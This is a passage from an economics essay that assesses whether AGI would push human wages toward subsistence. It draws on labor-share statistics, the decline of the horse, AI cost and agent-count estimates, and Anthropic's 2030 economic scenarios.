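The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people in the proof's pre-AGI economy have no compute and produce everything with their labor alone. Workers today owe much of their pay to computers, vehicles and buildings, and people who wanted to recreate the economy of 2025 in a zone would have to outbid AI companies for the equipment. This is why wages can fall in Trammell's robot example even under constant returns. In *Discussion*, their response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They point out that wages have historically fallen when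 machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

As Restrepo acknowledges, the proof also fails if the zone needs land, energy or minerals, because the AGI economy will compete for those too. Barnett assumes this competition, so the proof does not contradict his forecast. Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, the total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources. That is true of people as a group, but it does not help a worker who owns no land.

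Thompson and colleagues also question constant returns on the consumer's side. As people get richer, they spend more on things like health care, entertainment and education, and some of what they buy would lose its appeal if humans didn't provide it. Fans watch athletes partly because athletes are people who struggle and achieve something. This supports Tabarrok's argument about spending, at least for the few who can make a living from such work.

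Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will grow as Restrepo assumes. They report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than automation for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. If compute stayed expensive, the cap on human pay would stay high. But their chip data end in 2018, before the recent surge in Nvidia's computing capacity.

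### If some tasks stay out of reach

Barnett, Trammell and Restrepo all suppose that machines can eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also consider what happens if they can't. They measure a task's complexity by the compute a machine needs to do it. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines reach it and wages collapse. If there are always harder tasks, and enough of them, wages may rise forever, provided investment keeps up with automation. In their simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output eventually grows by 18 percent a year.

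Trammell calls their calculation of the final wage misguided. They choose two parameters to fit today's economy, then make machines perfect substitutes for labor by changing one and holding the other fixed. They could equally well hold a different combination fixed and get any wage. Trammell says he confirmed with Korinek that nothing in particular justifies the choice.

Korinek and Suh's result about scarce resources is closer to Barnett's concern. They start from the scenario in which machines can do more tasks each year but never all of them, and add a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce relative to capital. The fixed resource lowers the return on new machines until investors stop adding to them. Automation continues, so the same number of people compete for fewer and fewer tasks, and the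 capital stock no longer grows to keep their work valuable.

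## What history and current data show

In all these models, wages depend on how fast technology and capital grow compared with the supply of workers. Tabarrok and Barnett both use history to judge which will grow faster, but they draw on different centuries.

### Labor's share of output

In January, Tabarrok wrote that workers had received 50 to 60 percent of output for at least 200 years, even though machines had taken over almost everything people did in 1800. He attributed this stability to the extra spending and investment that automation brings and to the new work it creates, since many machines need people to build, supervise and repair them. Some new machines also replace old machines rather than people. He dismissed the apparent decline in workers' share since the 1990s as a measurement error, which he thought arose because employers now pay more compensation as health insurance and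 pensions.

That defense fails for the main official figure, which already includes employers' contributions to benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labor's share of output in American business outside farming at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* index fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 percent. The share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s, according to Scheid (2026).

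These recent figures are still within Tabarrok's range, but only because the range is wide. A fall from 62.4 to 52.8 percent means workers receive about 15 percent less of each dollar of output. A broader measure covers employees' pay and benefits across the whole economy but leaves out the earnings of the self-employed. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), that measure fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

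AI cannot explain most of the decline in the US labor share. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr as dating the start of the decline to 2001. In eleven other industrialized countries, labor's average share of income rose slightly between 1995 and 2021.

Pay has also risen while labor's share of output was falling. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, labor's share of American business output fell by about 6 percent, while hourly compensation rose by 9.5 percent after inflation. Output per hour grew by 20 percent, which more than made up for the smaller share.

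In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it will raise wages. They estimate that the share is above that level in the United States and all eleven other countries. They attribute 15.7 percent of American real wage growth from 1954 to 2019 to the falling share, and most of the rest to better technology and more capital.

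The 15.7 percent is less secure than the general point, because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour, which depends on the unit. In the simple case, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one (their American estimate is 0.92) and labor's share is 60 percent. If each hour of work uses $200 of capital, cutting labor's share by 1 percent raises wages by about 2.2 percent. But if we write the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, the cut lowers wages by about 2 percent. The results differ because they hold the level of technology fixed while changing the share, and what counts as the same technology depends on the units. Trammell made a similar objection to Korinek and Suh's calculation of the final wage.

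Autor and Kausik also warn that if labor's share of income fell because powerful firms kept more of the proceeds, the fall would have lowered wages. Either way, the share is a poor guide to Barnett's question, because in Restrepo's model it falls toward zero while wages hold up.

### Billions of extra workers

Tabarrok also argues that low-skilled workers' incomes have historically risen despite competition from more capable people. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities, better transport and telecommunications have put each worker in competition with tens or hundreds of millions of others.

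In February, Tabarrok credited wage growth mostly to technology and capital rather than comparative advantage. He reasoned that if wages could rise despite competition from other humans, who are "truly perfect substitutes", they should do even better when technology speeds up and the competitors are only partial substitutes. This fits poorly with his evidence in the same post that high-skilled and low-skilled people are not perfect substitutes for each other.

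The new explanation is more plausible than the old one, but it makes the argument depend on relative growth rates. The world's population grew from about 1 billion in 1800 to about 8 billion today, or roughly 0.9 percent a year, and technology and capital only had to outpace that. The computing capacity of Nvidia's chips doubles about every ten months, or grows about 130 percent a year. Technology and investment may accelerate too, but the fact that they outpaced slow population growth doesn't show whether they would keep up with growth this fast.

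Barnett's historical example is the pre-industrial economy, where population growth held wages near subsistence. When someone found a better way to farm, incomes rose for a while, more children survived, and the larger population had to share the same land. Suppose land receives 30 percent of income, technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, and tools and buildings grow along with the population. The population can then grow by a third of a percent a year without any change in wages, making it 2.7 times as large after 300 years. Conversely, wages rose in England after the Black Death killed a large part of the population.

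Both examples are consistent with Barnett's formula. Before industrialization, population growth used up the gains from technology, and afterwards those gains outpaced population growth. Part of the reason is that families in richer countries began having fewer children, so higher incomes stopped producing more workers. Investors, by contrast, will build more AIs when AIs earn more. In that respect, AIs would behave more like a pre-industrial population than a modern one, except that hunger would not stop their growth.

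### The horse comparison

The number of horses in the United States fell about 85 percent between 1910 and 1960, as cars, trucks and tractors took over their work. In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief used their decline to warn about the future of human workers. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, and his warning seemed to be coming true, but unemployment has mostly been far lower since.

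Tabarrok argues that horses were unlucky in ways that people are not. One difference he gives is that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses. Engines were about a hundred times better at everything, so horses had little to gain from specializing. Horses would have had more to gain if engines had been a hundred times better at hauling but only twice as good at plowing.

This describes the engines of 1960 better than those of 1910. The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge and could plow but not work between rows of growing crops. The first tractor that could do both, the McCormick-Deering Farmall, appeared in 1924, and rubber tires later made tractors useful for hauling. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor. In 1915, a tractor company's sales booklet had assured farmers that "some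 horses will always have to be kept". Engines became close substitutes for horses only after decades of engineering, so AI's uneven abilities today are weak evidence that AI will stay uneven.

Tabarrok also says that horses, unlike people, cannot use technology or capital. Horses can't drive tractors, but people built equipment for them for centuries. A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times as much cargo as one pulling a cart.

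Even the railways increased demand for horses overall. The number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought passengers and goods that needed local transport, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses per person was still growing in 1900.

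In 1900, someone could have used Tabarrok's historical argument to predict a secure future for horses, because new technology had repeatedly made them more productive and given them new work. That stopped once engines could do nearly all of their jobs, because buying an engine was more profitable than buying equipment for a horse. Unlike horses, people can learn to use new tools and change occupations, but this helps only while some tools work better with a person than without one.

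Horses kept a comparative advantage throughout. Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre a day or do 5 ton-miles of hauling, where a ton-mile means moving one ton one mile, and a tractor can plow 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. If the horse plows an acre, the tractor has time for another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

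Cheaper feed did not save horses either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Owners still had to pay for stables, veterinary care and the labor of looking after the animals, and those costs probably fell much less. The comparison with people is weaker here, since AGI could make housing and medicine cheaper as well as food, though not land.

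The last difference Tabarrok gives is that people will own the AIs, whereas horses never owned engines. People spent the extra income from engines on things that horses could not provide, but they can spend the income from AI on each other's work. As with restaurant service, this supports wages only if the owners want something that AIs cannot supply more cheaply. Horses still work mostly where customers specifically want a horse, such as in racing and pony rides.

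The 85 percent figure also measures the number of horses, which depended on whether owners thought them worth keeping and breeding. The number of humans doesn't depend on employers in that way. Barnett's forecast more closely resembles the case of a horse whose work no longer covers the cost of keeping it. The history supports him on that point, because it shows that centuries of rising productivity do not guarantee that a worker will remain worth the cost of subsistence.

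History cannot show what would happen to human wages if machines could do everything, because automation has always been partial. For example, farms that replaced all their horses with tractors still needed people to drive the tractors.

### The price and number of AIs

Barnett's argument needs AI labor to become cheap. In a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, using a different set of benchmarks that included software engineering.

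In the delivery example, the human wage collapsed when the price of an hour of AI work fell from $200 to $1. If either rate applied to whole jobs, that fall would take about two years at 13-fold a year, or a little over three at 5-fold. But a benchmark question is much narrower than a job. Nobody can yet measure the price of an AI that does everything a courier or a nurse does, because no such AI is for sale. The first one might be very expensive, and human wages would then depend on how far its price fell.

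The argument also depends on AIs multiplying quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI published Jason Li's estimate of how many AI agents could run at once on the chips shipped through 2027. Li used the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many copies a chip can serve, and tests of how efficiently chips run AI models. Li estimated that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models.

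The frontier figure equals 1 to 5 percent of the world's 3.5 billion workers. Because agents can run all week instead of 40 hours, they would provide about 4 to 20 percent as many working hours as those people do. That would be a very large addition to the workforce in a few years, but it is tiny compared with the 3,125-fold increase in labor that would push a $200 daily wage down to the cost of food in Barnett's simplest model. Billions of agents using open models would come closer in number, but they would be less capable. Li's estimate also describes how many agents the hardware could support, not how many will be doing useful work.

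### How much work AI can take over

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether AI can replace workers. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the result was judged at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

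The Remote Labor Index shows very rapid progress toward one part of Barnett's premise. It covers self-contained projects that people can do remotely, and leaves out physical work and most of what an employee does between projects, so even a score of 100 percent would not show that AI could replace a person in every job. In a November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Kelly Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own work tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

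AI is already substituting for some human labor. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in August 2026, and one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor.

### Pay and employment now

American workers' real pay has recently stagnated. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly compensation in nonfarm business rose by 3.7 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026 but fell by 0.1 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.2 percent. Inflation explains much of the weakness, since consumer prices rose at an annual rate of about 6 percent in that quarter.

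Employment is not collapsing either. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). There is also no clear productivity boom. Output per hour has grown by 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

These figures measure wages directly, but in an economy where AI still does only part of the work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that the effects so far may be small because AI's economic impact will remain modest or because a much larger change has only just begun. In their projections, the paths hardly separate until after 2027, so we cannot tell from current data which one the economy is on.

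### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues published their projections through the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that develops and sells AI. They say the scenarios are not predictions, and they assign no probabilities to them. Each scenario makes assumptions about how much work AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it raises productivity. Their model then calculates the effects on the American economy in 2030.

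| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of the tasks that cognitive workers, such as managers, professionals and office staff, did in 2025. Their wages fall below what they would have been without AI, while electricians and construction workers earn a third more. Total labor income is almost the same as without AI, because higher unemployment offsets the higher average wage. Nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital.

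The average wage depends heavily on how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. In the main version of the extreme scenario, a 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital leads investors to supply about 3 percent more, and the average wage ends up 9.7 percent above the path without AI. If they supply only 1 percent more, the average wage ends up 9.2 percent below that path. If capital is available without limit at its usual return, the average wage ends up 30.1 percent above it. These results support Barnett's point that wages can fall when capital fails to keep up, though a 9 percent reduction would leave the average wage far above subsistence.

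The scenarios also leave out rapid progress in robotics. In them, wages outside cognitive work rise because AI makes the economy richer while physical jobs still need people. Under Barnett's definition of AGI, machines could do those jobs too, so displaced office workers could not avoid competing with machines by becoming electricians.
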